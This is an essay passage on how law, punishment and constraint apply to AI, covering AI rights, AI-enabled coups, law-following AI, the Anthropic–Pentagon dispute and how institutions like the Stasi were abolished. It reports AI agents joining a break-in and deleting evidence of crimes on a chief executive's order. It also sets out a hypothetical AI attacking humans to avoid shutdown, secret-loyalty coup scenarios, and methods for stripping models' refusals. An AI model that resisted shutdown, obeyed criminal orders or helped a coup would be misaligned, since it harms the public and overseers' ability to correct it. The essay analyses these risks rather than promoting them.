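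The legal theorist Veitch (2025) goes further in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, claiming that autonomous AI is neither motivated by sanctions nor susceptible to them, and that it is moving beyond the distinction between legal and illegal. His clearest case is "decentralised" AI, in which agents run on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls) and manage their own money and computing power. A court may then have no owner to summon. Most AI does have an owner, though, and a company remains a legal person however strangely its product behaves. Veitch himself treats the companies that train models on other people's work as ordinary parties to a legal dispute.

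The Hugging Face break-in shows how AI agents can create a gap in criminal liability and how negligence law might fill it. If OpenAI's employees had broken in themselves, prosecutors could have considered computer crime charges, which generally require intent. But the employees did not intend a break-in, and the agents that carried it out cannot stand trial. A court could still ask whether the company was negligent, because staff had looked into an alert two weeks earlier and let the test continue.

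### Putting the machine on trial

In 2015 Swiss police seized Random Darknet Shopper, a piece of software made as an art project. It had $100 in bitcoin to spend each week on an online market, and it had bought ecstasy and a Hungarian passport for display in a gallery. The police later returned the software and its purchases, except the ecstasy, to its makers.

Abbott and Sarch consider when the law might need to convict a machine. It doesn't need to when a hacker uses AI to rob bank accounts, because the hacker has committed the crime. If the theft unexpectedly brings down an electricity grid, a legislature could make the hacker liable for that too, much as some legal systems treat a burglar as a murderer when a householder dies of shock. Their hard case is an automated shopper that a university uses to buy course materials. It learns from students' online discussions to order radioactive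 material, and students die. Everyone who built or used the shopper took reasonable care, and nobody could have foreseen the order.

Convicting the shopper would not deter other software, since developers do not design it to respond to criminal penalties. It might still lead developers to build their systems more carefully, since they could lose a valuable system to a court. A conviction might also give victims some satisfaction. Abbott and Sarch answer the objection that software feels nothing by arguing that the law may count a penalty as punishment if people normally find it unpleasant, even when a particular offender does not. They also consider whether a machine could have interests without feelings, as a plant has an interest in water, and acknowledge that other philosophers consider such interests too minimal to matter.

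They decide against punishing AI because courts would need a way to find a guilty mind in software, legislatures would have to make software a legal person, and personhood might bring other rights. They prefer modest new offences for people and wider civil liability for the remaining cases. They acknowledge having no evidence that hard cases are common and note that the balance might change as AI does more. The deterrent benefit they find comes entirely from the effect on humans, which supports their conclusion, because a court can fine humans without first convicting their software.

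### Giving an AI system something to lose

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers the case where *L* = 0 and proposes raising *L*. It describes a hypothetical AI at roughly human level or above that can plan over long periods and has goals that differ from its owner's. The law treats the AI as property, so its owner may delete or retrain it at will, and has a strong commercial reason to do so if a replacement would serve the company better. The AI therefore expects to be deleted or retrained whether or not it misbehaves, and a legal threat cannot deter it, just as an extra penalty cannot deter somebody who already faces execution.

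They model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs, in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. If both hold back, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking yields more whatever the other side does (5,000 against 3,000, or 1,000 against nothing), so both attack and end up worse off than if both had held back. For humans, "attack" includes shutdown and retraining, so in this model the corrections that Masley recommends give the AI a reason to strike first.

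They argue that a promise not to shut the AI down would not solve the problem, because humans could not credibly commit to keeping it as the AI grew more capable. They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI might provide a cure for a disease in return for computing power to use for its own purposes. Each exchange leaves both sides better off, and over many exchanges the expected gains from trade could exceed what either side would get by attacking.

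An AI with property would also have something for a court to take. Courts could fine it in proportion to the breach, or bar it from certain kinds of business, as they do with a dishonest lawyer. In the example at the start of this section, with *g* = 50 and *p* = 0.1, the AI would need to have more than 500 at stake, counting only what it valued and expected to keep if it behaved.

The obvious danger of letting an AI hold wealth is that it could spend it on weapons, political influence or making itself more capable, and its gain from misconduct might grow faster than its fear of loss. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could make an AI impossible to defeat when humans would otherwise have had some chance. They suggest attaching duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human supervision. Penalties would reflect how much a breach would help the AI escape control,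 even if the breach had not yet hurt anyone. They would also deny AIs a right to copy themselves and any general right to privacy.

Whether the bargain is worth making depends heavily on the model. In it, conflict with a moderately powerful AI is practically certain unless the AI has rights, so rights can hardly make conflict more likely. The case for rights is much weaker if developers can build AIs whose goals are close enough to their own, or can keep control of AIs whose goals aren't. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that different payoffs would produce a different game. They also treat all the AIs as a single player and leave open how to tell one AI from another. A court would have to settle that question before it could decide whose account to fine.

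They point out that the law already grants these rights to corporations, which are also non-human and often pursue goals the public does not share. But a corporation contains people who have their own reasons to fear the law, as noted in Arbital's comparison, and an AI with a bank account would contain no such people.

### Punishing the developer

The practical reply to most of this is that the machine doesn't need to fear punishment, because its developer does. As Masley notes, even minor bad publicity can cost Waymo a lot of money, so the company has a strong incentive to change how its cars drive.

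The reply works best when one company holds the weights, earns money from them and can correct the model. Even then, it faces all the difficulties of punishing companies. A small developer may be judgment proof, meaning that it could cause far more damage than it could pay for. Shavell finds this problem less severe where the law holds firms liable only for carelessness, because a firm can then avoid liability by taking proper care. But courts may not know what proper care is for a new technology.

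One remedy is to require developers to hold minimum assets or carry liability insurance, as drivers must in many countries. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that insurance gives firms more reason to take care when insurers can observe how careful they are, and less when insurers cannot. An insurer of AI would therefore want access to a developer's tests and logs. Minimum asset requirements could shut out small developers who do little harm.

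A court can fine a developer for releasing an open-weight model, but the person who misuses a copy may be anonymous or unable to pay. A state that builds a model into its own police force would have to punish itself. The East German guards went on trial only after another state had taken over the courts.

The maximum fines now in law vary widely. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the European Union's AI Act to fine the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many tasks, up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For practices that the Act bans, such as certain kinds of social scoring, the maximum is 7 per cent or 35 million euros. California's law on the most advanced models allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million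 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

For a developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the largest European fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models would be 600 million euros. If the Commission detected and fully punished one breach in ten, the threat would deter only breaches worth less than 60 million euros to the company. At the same odds, a single Californian penalty would deter only breaches worth less than $100,000. These sums leave out lawsuits by victims, lost customers and repeated violations, any of which could cost more than the fine. They also assume the maximum penalty, which regulators seldom impose.

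The incidents of 2026 have so far led to investigations. Besides the subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, OpenAI faces an inquiry by US senator Josh Hawley into the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reports that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so the breach cannot have prompted it. As of early October, no regulator appears to have fined OpenAI over the breach.

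## Constraint: what changes when orders no longer need people to carry them out

A constraint prevents harm, whereas a fine or a prison sentence comes afterward, if at all. One of the oldest constraints on rulers is that their orders have no effect until other people carry them out. Soldiers can refuse to fire, clerks can misplace a file on purpose, and drivers can call in sick. If machines did the work of all these people, a ruler would have much less reason to worry about whether they would cooperate.

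### Why rulers depend on people who can refuse

Étienne de La Boétie, a young French lawyer, argued in his mid-sixteenth-century *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* that a tyrant has two eyes and two hands like anyone else, so he can watch and beat millions of people only if they lend him theirs. La Boétie described a hierarchy in which five or six people have the tyrant's ear and control six hundred more, who in turn control six thousand, with each level living off the one below. If enough of these people stopped serving, he argued, the tyrant would fall without anyone striking him.

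In *On Violence* (1970), Hannah Arendt distinguished power, the ability of people to act together, from violence, which relies on weapons. She argued that weapons are useless to a government whose orders nobody obeys, and that even a ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. She made one exception for robot soldiers, which she thought could let one man destroy whomever he pleased by pressing a button.

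In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), the American political scientist Gene Sharp argued that each source of a ruler's power, such as labour, skills, money and the ability to punish, depends on cooperation. He listed 198 methods of protest and of withdrawing that cooperation.

The weak point in all three accounts is that a ruler needs the cooperation of some people, who need not be the people he mistreats. When mass protests began in Bahrain in 2011, its police included many recruits from Pakistan and other countries. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also sent forces to help the monarchy, which survived. Guards are less likely to refuse an order to attack a crowd if they have no relatives in it, as would always be the case with machines.

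### The guardianship dilemma

Even willing guards are a danger to the ruler, because a force strong enough to protect him is usually strong enough to overthrow him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperor's bodyguard, murdered the emperor Pertinax and auctioned the throne to Didius Julianus.

Rulers try to manage the danger by paying guards well, promoting relatives and dividing the armed forces into rival services. But rival services cooperate badly in a war, and a general promoted for loyalty may be a poor commander.

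*The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015), by Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev, uses a mathematical model of the relationship between a ruler and his army to question the standard reasoning. Officers who overthrow a ruler inherit his enemies, so a serious threat makes taking power less attractive and can make an army more loyal. In the model, disloyalty arises when officers think the threat is milder than the ruler does. The dilemma may therefore be less severe than it looks, but a ruler still has to consider what his guards want.

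### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

In the autumn of 1989 opponents of East Germany's communist government marched through Leipzig every Monday. Before the march of 9 October, a local newspaper printed a letter from the commander of a factory militia, who said his men were ready to defend socialism with weapons if necessary. The government had praised China's leaders for crushing the protests in Beijing that June. By the evening of the march it had assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen in the city, by common estimates.

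About 70,000 people marched, far more than the week before. Six well-known residents, among them the conductor Kurt Masur and three local party officials, had written an appeal for calm, which loudspeakers broadcast across the city centre. The acting head of the party in the district, Helmut Hackenberg, telephoned Berlin for instructions, and Egon Krenz, then a senior member of the leadership, promised to ring back. Hackenberg did not wait. He ordered the forces to pull back and act only in self-defence, and Krenz approved the order when he rang back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later, and within the following year the state and its secret police were gone.

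Most of the force turned up that evening and waited for an order that nobody wanted to give. Some militiamen had stayed away, and officers could not be sure how the rest would behave. There was no mass mutiny, though people often describe the evening as a refusal to shoot. The need for people to carry out the order acted as a constraint mainly by causing uncertainty and delay. Hackenberg had to guess what would happen if he gave the order, and nobody in Berlin wanted to take responsibility for it.

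The constraint can fail when leaders find other people to obey, as they did in Beijing in 1989. That May, Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators. His superiors replaced him, and his troops took part in the killings of 3 and 4 June. A military court later sent him to prison for five years.

### How often security forces change sides

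Sharon Erickson Nepstad compared six uprisings in *Nonviolent Revolutions* (2011), choosing one success and one failure from each of three types of regime. She paired East Germany with China, Chile with Panama, and the Philippines with Kenya. Defection by the security forces most clearly separated the successes from the failures. Six cases are too few to show how common the pattern is.

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan examined a much larger sample of 323 major campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. The mainly nonviolent campaigns achieved their aims 53 per cent of the time and the mainly violent ones 26 per cent. The largest nonviolent campaigns had about a 60 per cent chance of causing defections in the security forces, much higher than the smallest. They report that nonviolent campaigns that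 caused defections were 46 times as likely to succeed as those that did not. This figure almost certainly compares odds, because if it compared probabilities, campaigns without defections would have nearly always failed.

The figure also exaggerates the effect of defections. Soldiers often abandon a government because it is already losing, so some campaigns would have won anyway. A yes-or-no record of defection also doesn't distinguish a few deserters from a whole army that stays in barracks. The figures still support the claim that governments rarely survive a large uprising once their forces leave them. Chenoweth later found that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, so rulers were already getting better at resisting them before AI could do much to help.

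### How AI could remove the constraint

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the non-profit Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slower process that needs no conspirators, in which governments replace officials and soldiers with AI for ordinary reasons and gradually stop needing the public. Both accounts depend on the same chain of premises.

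One premise is that an illegitimate government has always needed many helpers. The history above mostly supports this, although a few hundred soldiers have often been enough to start a coup. Such coups succeed when everyone else stays at home, but the plotters still need officials and police to work for them the next day.

Another premise is that AI will become able to do the helpers' work, which is more plausible for some jobs than for others. Secret police once needed people to open letters and listen to telephone calls, but a language model can already read intercepted messages. Arresting somebody still takes a person or a very capable robot. An army of machines would also need mechanics and workers at power stations and chip factories, all of whom could strike. But the ruler would need fewer people, and could pick them more carefully and pay them better.

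The argument also assumes that AI systems will obey the people in charge. Davidson and his co-authors describe military and government leaders who replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them alone. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested AI agents in a simulated company whose chief executive ordered them to delete messages that pointed to fraud and violence against a whistleblower. Some agents deleted the messages, a few of them after discussing the evidence of a crime in their reasoning. Others refused, and at least one, running OpenAI's GPT-5.2, sent an urgent warning that an employee might be lying injured in the basement. Existing models therefore differ in how far they obey a criminal order, at least in a simulation.

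Finally, rulers must want to make the exchange. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives three reasons they would. Rival states may gain an advantage by automating first, and software may cost less than officials. AI systems also do not take bribes, build their own followings or object on principle, if their owners can control them. The third reason would appeal to a ruler worried about the guardianship dilemma.

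Replacing human guards with AI might not solve the dilemma, though. Davidson and his co-authors also warn of secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could train a military system that passes every security test and later takes part in a coup on his behalf. A ruler who distrusted his guards and replaced them with such a system would depend on engineers he didn't trust either. Until somebody can check a model for hidden loyalties, a cautious dictator has a reason to keep some human guards.

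In the slower version, the security forces can refuse particular orders from a government, and they can overthrow it or let somebody else do so if it treats them or their families too badly. Automation weakens both restraints, while better surveillance lets the police break up a protest before it grows large enough to cause defections. A government that lived on the profits of AI companies would also resemble the oil states mentioned earlier, with less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that elections will continue, but that politicians will increasingly rely on AI systems for advice, draft laws and their understanding of existing law.

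*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. Wars, chip shortages or public opposition could interrupt that progress, and people who still have votes and jobs could object long before the process was complete. *Gradual Disempowerment* answers this kind of objection by arguing that companies enriched by automation would use their money to influence governments and public opinion, and that countries that held back would fall behind those that did not.

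### A thousand soldiers and a thousand copies

A calculation shows why it matters whether an order goes to many people or to many copies of one model. Suppose a ruler orders 1,000 soldiers to fire on a crowd, and the order fails if 100 or more refuse. Each soldier refuses with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The number of refusals then has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of about 13. The chance that fewer than 100 refuse is far below one in a trillion, so the order almost certainly fails.

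Now suppose the ruler gives the order to 1,000 armed machines that all run the same model. The model also refuses with probability 0.2, but every copy makes the same choice, so the order succeeds with probability 0.8. The machines are as reluctant on average as the soldiers. The ruler benefits because the order now depends on one decision instead of a thousand.

| Who receives the order | Chance of refusal | Chance that the order succeeds |
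|---|---|---|
| 1,000 soldiers who decide independently | 20% each | Practically none |
| 10 companies of 100 soldiers, each acting as one | 20% per company | 11% |
| 1,000 copies of one model | 20% | 80% |
| 1,000 soldiers who decide independently | 5% each | Practically certain |
| 1,000 copies of one model | 5% | 95% |
| 1,000 copies of one model | 99% | 1% |

Real soldiers do not decide independently, because they talk to each other, fear the same officers and watch what the others do. If each company of 100 acts as one and has a 0.8 chance of obeying, the chance that all ten companies obey, as the order requires, is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. If the whole force acted as one, it would be no harder to command than the machines. Armies train soldiers to act together partly for this reason, and a government can send in troops from a distant province who have not been talking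 to the locals.

Soldiers' influence on one another can also help the crowd. A soldier who would never refuse alone may do so once he sees ten others lower their rifles, and Hackenberg had to consider that refusals might spread.

Copies of a model may also behave less uniformly than the example assumes. In the Hugging Face break-in, about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. This is weak evidence that the others refused, since they may have been busy with something else, but it shows that agents of the same kind can act differently when they have different tasks and messages.

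The lower rows of the table show that copying can sometimes restrain a ruler. If soldiers refuse only 5 per cent of the time, 1,000 of them will almost never produce 100 refusals, while 1,000 copies of a model with the same tendency will block the order one time in twenty. Copying helps the ruler when the chance that each one refuses is above the share of refusals needed to stop him, here 10 per cent, and hinders him when it is below. If a developer could train its model to refuse such orders 99 per cent of the time, the model would be a better safeguard than most armies.

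That safeguard weakens if the ruler can keep asking. If each wording of an order has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who tries a hundred wordings has a 63 per cent chance that at least one will work. A colonel who refuses will remember the first request and may tell others about it, but a model restored to its original state will not remember it, so whether outsiders find out may depend on somebody keeping the logs and letting them read them.

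Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. In the example, if there were ten different models with 100 copies each, the ruler would again face ten separate companies. The protection would be smaller if the ten developers used similar data and training methods, because their models might then make the same choice.

### Building AI that refuses unlawful orders

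*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in important settings, above all government, be built to be loyal to their principals only within the law. They would refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law even when ordered to. The paper calls an AI agent that would break the law for its principal an "AI henchman", and argues that a government staffed largely by henchmen would be much more prone to tyranny than one staffed by people.

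Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate statutes into code, which is hopeless for a rule that depends on what is "reasonable". O'Keefe and colleagues point out that language models can already read laws as written and reason about them with some reliability. A future agent could look up the relevant statute, track changes to it and consult a lawyer in a hard case.

O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties on AI agents themselves without making them legal persons. The law already gives young children rights but few duties, and they see no contradiction in the reverse, an entity with duties and no rights. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, they write, but if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, the law could reasonably require it to do so. The people who build and direct the agents would remain responsible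 for making them obey the law.

The proposal matters most where punishment is least effective. Officials and the state are often immune from lawsuits over their official acts, so the threat of a lawsuit may not deter them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) say in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that a government should verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told to break it, before giving them any of its power.

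Under military law, soldiers are expected to disobey an order to harm innocent civilians, as *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes. This duty makes sense only if soldiers can judge the order and be held responsible for their judgment, and most people agree that AI systems can't be morally responsible in this way. Developers can still design AI systems to decline certain commands, although people disagree about which ones.

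*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds that giving AI systems legal duties is easier than making them obey the law both in tests and outside them. Legal systems, including Spain's, already recognise bodies that have duties but lack full legal personality.

The more basic objection is that whoever controls a model's training also controls what it refuses. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight models and found that refusal in each depended largely on a single pattern in the model's internal activity. Deleting the pattern stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests. Newer models may resist these methods better, but someone who has the weights can keep trying others.

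Law-following AI therefore protects the public best when the developer keeps the weights and the government only rents the service. With an open-weight model, any skilled user can try to train the refusals out. A state that builds a model into its own army can decide what the model will refuse, unless a court or parliament has the power to inspect the training.

A ruler can also change the law. East German border guards acted under a statute that permitted shooting in some circumstances, and an AI that followed East German law as the government interpreted it might have fired too. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on constitutional and criminal law partly because a government cannot rewrite a constitution as easily as an order. But someone must still decide what the constitution means when the president and the courts disagree.

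A model confident enough to refuse a tyrant might also wrongly refuse an elected government. That would raise the guardianship dilemma again and conflict with corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to let its authorised overseers correct it.

### When the supplier refuses

In 2026 the United States had a public dispute over who decides what a military AI system will refuse. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Anthropic's model Claude. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that in talks over the winter the department demanded access for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic would not allow Claude to run fully autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of people in the United States.

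Both limits go beyond the law, so a model that refused only illegal orders would not have satisfied Anthropic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in February that the law had fallen behind the technology. Government agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine scattered records into a picture of almost anyone's life. The government held that elected leaders, not a contractor, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool.

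On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the department six months to phase them out. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day. On 3 March the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had normally kept for firms linked to foreign adversaries. He did so under two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a different court.

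Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that designating it a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. Her order blocked the designation, the instruction to federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and the ban on military contractors doing unrelated business with it. But she left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another supplier, as Popular AI (2026) stressed in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

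The government won the other case on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the law in the California case defines the risk as sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. The dissenting judge thought both laws required malicious intent.

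The majority relied partly on Claude's refusals. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had shown that Claude declined to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The judges found it reasonable for the department to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

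The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic had resolved the refusals by the time of the ruling, and that the court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court thus accepted that a company that controls a model's training can influence what the model will do, and treated this as a reason to exclude the supplier. The same reasoning might extend to a model trained to refuse unlawful orders, although the court did not have to decide that.

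Anthropic refused whole categories of use in advance, with lawyers and after months of negotiation, whereas a soldier refuses a particular order, usually in a crisis, at personal risk and knowing only what he can see. Anthropic's decision also covered every copy of Claude the department might use. The department could respond by changing supplier, much as China's leaders replaced General Xu. A supplier's refusal can stop a government only if the other suppliers also refuse or their models are not good enough.

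The refusal also did not stop the armed forces from using Claude for other work. CNBC reported that they used it to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed. The department had set a deadline of 30 September for ending all its activities involving Anthropic. On 20 November Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a broader description than the two limits Anthropic had insisted on.

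The second designation remains in force, and contractors may have to remove Anthropic's products from their work for the department. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

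A victory for Anthropic would protect a supplier that refuses, but it would not require the department to use a model with limits it dislikes. The department could also train an open-weight model on its own computers to accept the orders that Anthropic's terms rule out. No supplier could then refuse, and the constraint would depend on the people who trained the model.

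## How agencies and secret services have been abolished

A restrained institution can try again later, so societies sometimes abolish it entirely. People who say AI systems would be harder to shut down than institutions seldom say how hard institutions are to shut down. Many voters, and for a long time many political scientists, have believed that a government agency is permanent once founded.

### How long agencies last

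Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, tested this belief by comparing the organisations inside US federal departments in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. Of the 175 organisations in 1923, 148 (85 per cent) still existed fifty years later. On average, about one in 300 disappeared each year.

Kaufman's method favours survivors. An agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973 is on neither list. The Works Progress Administration, for example, employed millions of Americans during the Depression but lasted only from 1935 to 1943, so he could not count it as a death. His sample also contained many old bodies that did the basic work of the state. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen's *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (2010) notes that he readily admitted the bias.

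Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, instead followed agencies from their founding. Of the 426 agencies that the federal government created between 1946 and 1997, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. Lewis gives the share as 62 per cent, though his numbers come to 59 per cent. About one agency in 26 ended each year, more than ten times the rate in Kaufman's sample. Listed companies disappear even faster. About half of those in North America are gone within ten years, often because another firm has bought them.

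Lewis also cites Kaufman's result as 27 deaths among 421 organisations, which makes agencies look more durable than Kaufman found them to be. The 421 include 246 organisations that were new on the 1973 list. None of these could have been among the deaths, because they had to exist in 1973 to be listed.

The two men also defined death differently. Kaufman counted an organisation as alive as long as it remained a distinct unit, even if its name, department and duties changed. Lewis did not count a change of name or a move to another department as a death, but he counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions all changed, even if its staff carried on. The General Accounting Office became the Government Accountability Office in 2004, according to the U.S. Government Manual's *History of Agency Organizational Changes* (2020), and it is the same agency under either definition.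 The Council on Economic Policy, from Lewis's period, is a less clear-cut example. It was founded in 1973 and another body absorbed it a year later, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

| Study | Agencies counted | What counted as an end | Gone by the end of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 that existed in 1923 | Disappearance as a distinct unit | 27 (15%) by 1973 |
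| Lewis | 426 founded from 1946 to 1997 | Abolition, or a change of name, location and functions together | 251 (59%) by 1997 |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 founded from 1933 to 1936 | Abolition, merger or split | 47 (75%) by 2007 |

Lewis thinks politics explains many of these terminations. In his data, an agency's yearly risk of termination was about two-thirds higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office at its founding. The risk roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress, because fewer of the agency's defenders could then block a closure.

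Opponents are not the only people who close agencies. Boin and colleagues studied agencies from President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. Democrats had founded them, and a Democratic president and Congress closed 83 per cent of those that ended. Many were emergency bodies, and those that provided relief to the poor lasted only eight years on average.

James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found that those that missed their targets were no more likely to close than those that met them. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced.

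### What keeps an agency alive

If a president created an agency by executive order, a later president can generally abolish it the same way. If Congress created it by statute, Congress has to repeal the statute, and opponents in either chamber may be able to block the repeal. Lewis found that agencies created by statute ended at about half the rate of other agencies.

Legislators can further protect an agency by giving its heads fixed terms or placing it outside any department. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, warns that if the agencies a president can least direct are also the ones that last, each new president would control less of the government than the one before.

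A legislature can stop an agency from operating without repealing its statute by refusing to fund it. In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress did this to the US Bureau of Mines, which dated from the early twentieth century. The bureau closed within three months, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs. It had previously survived the creation of a rival agency that was also responsible for keeping miners safe.

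An agency's staff have salaries and pensions to defend, and often a union or civil service rules to help them. They also know where the files are and what the contracts say, so whoever closes the agency needs their help.

An agency's clients defend it because they have much more to lose than each taxpayer has to gain. Suppose an agency spends its entire budget of 100 million dollars a year on 10,000 farms. Closing it would cost each farm 10,000 dollars a year and save each of 100 million taxpayers one dollar. The farmers will travel to the capital to protest the closure, but hardly any taxpayers will go there to support it.

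Finally, somebody may still have to do an abolished agency's work. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the commission's remaining duties. Lewis accepts that the federal government rarely gives up an activity once it has the legal authority for it. His death rate therefore measures how often organisations end, which is much more often than their activities do.

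### The end of the Stasi

The East German Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, had most of these protections, and it was also armed. For almost forty years it spied on the population for the ruling party. In January 1990 a government official reported that it had employed 85,000 full-time staff and 109,000 informants, and that its weapons included 124,593 pistols. The historian Walter Süß notes, in an extract in the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Runder Tisch und der Sturm auf die Stasi-Zentrale*, that the counts of staff and informants both left out some categories. *Stasi raus*, a document collection from Germany's Federal Archives, puts the number of informants at about 180,000.

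The East German government had no plans to dissolve the Stasi when the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November 1989, according to *Dissolving the Stasi* (The Berlin Wall). On 17 November it renamed the ministry the Office for National Security and put one of the old minister's deputies in charge. The service expected to carry on under the new name. Its commander in Dresden reported that 80 to 85 per cent of his informants were willing to continue. He had also placed 80 to 100 of them in the new opposition groups, some as leaders.

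Meanwhile Stasi staff were destroying files, and people noticed the smoke. On 4 December a women's group in Erfurt asked the public prosecutor to stop the destruction, and citizens then forced their way into the Stasi's district office. Others did the same in Suhl, Rostock and Leipzig that day, and across the country within days. Prosecutors usually came too and sealed the safes and archive rooms. In Suhl the guards used a chemical irritant and a water hose against a crowd of about 3,000. Otherwise the staff offered no violent resistance, according to Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection from the Stasi archive.

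The Stasi had always acted for the ruling party, and by then the party was unable to give orders. Parliament had deleted the party's leading role from the constitution on 1 December, and the party's central committee had resigned two days later. The head of the renamed service sent local offices telegrams in quick succession. In some he told them to stop destroying files, in others to push the occupiers back, and in others to cooperate with them.

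The Central Round Table, where the old regime and the opposition negotiated, demanded the service's dissolution at its first meeting, during the night before 8 December. Prime Minister Hans Modrow ordered it the same day. But on 14 December his cabinet decided to create two smaller successors, with about 10,000 and 4,000 staff. The Berlin headquarters also kept operating because nobody had occupied it.

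The Stasi legally ceased to exist on 13 January 1990, forty days after the occupation in Erfurt, but two days later 32,500 people still worked there. That afternoon tens of thousands of demonstrators gathered outside the headquarters while a citizens' committee was inside arranging an orderly handover. The crowd pressed so hard against the steel gate that a priest on the committee, Martin Montag, feared people would be crushed and told a policeman to open it. For years, many people suspected that the Stasi had staged the break-in to discredit its opponents. Süß thinks this unlikely, because the leadership was trying to avoid escalation.

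Winding up the organisation took several more months. The committee in charge grew out of a working group of about 30 people. According to a parliamentary record (Volkskammer, 1990), it needed weeks before it could act. It also had to employ former Stasi officers, because nobody else understood how the service worked. Some of their old colleagues used the time to take money or property and hide evidence of what they had done.

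By 20 December the service had dismissed 14,573 people. Of these, 10,552 went to jobs in the wider economy, where staff at many workplaces protested against taking them. The other 4,021 moved to the customs service or to passport control at the border, so more than a quarter of the first group to leave were still working for the state.

Nobody knows how many files the Stasi's staff destroyed. The department for passport control and tourism alone recorded that paper mills had disposed of about 173 tonnes and that another 37 tonnes were waiting. About 111 kilometres of shelved records survive. According to *The files are ours*, the Stasi had kept files on four million East Germans and two million West Germans. Since the end of 1991, a law has let people see what the Stasi collected about them.

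The foreign intelligence branch persuaded the Round Table to let it dissolve itself, and it destroyed most of its records. But the US Central Intelligence Agency had obtained microfilm copies of the branch's card index and later gave Germany copies of much of the material.

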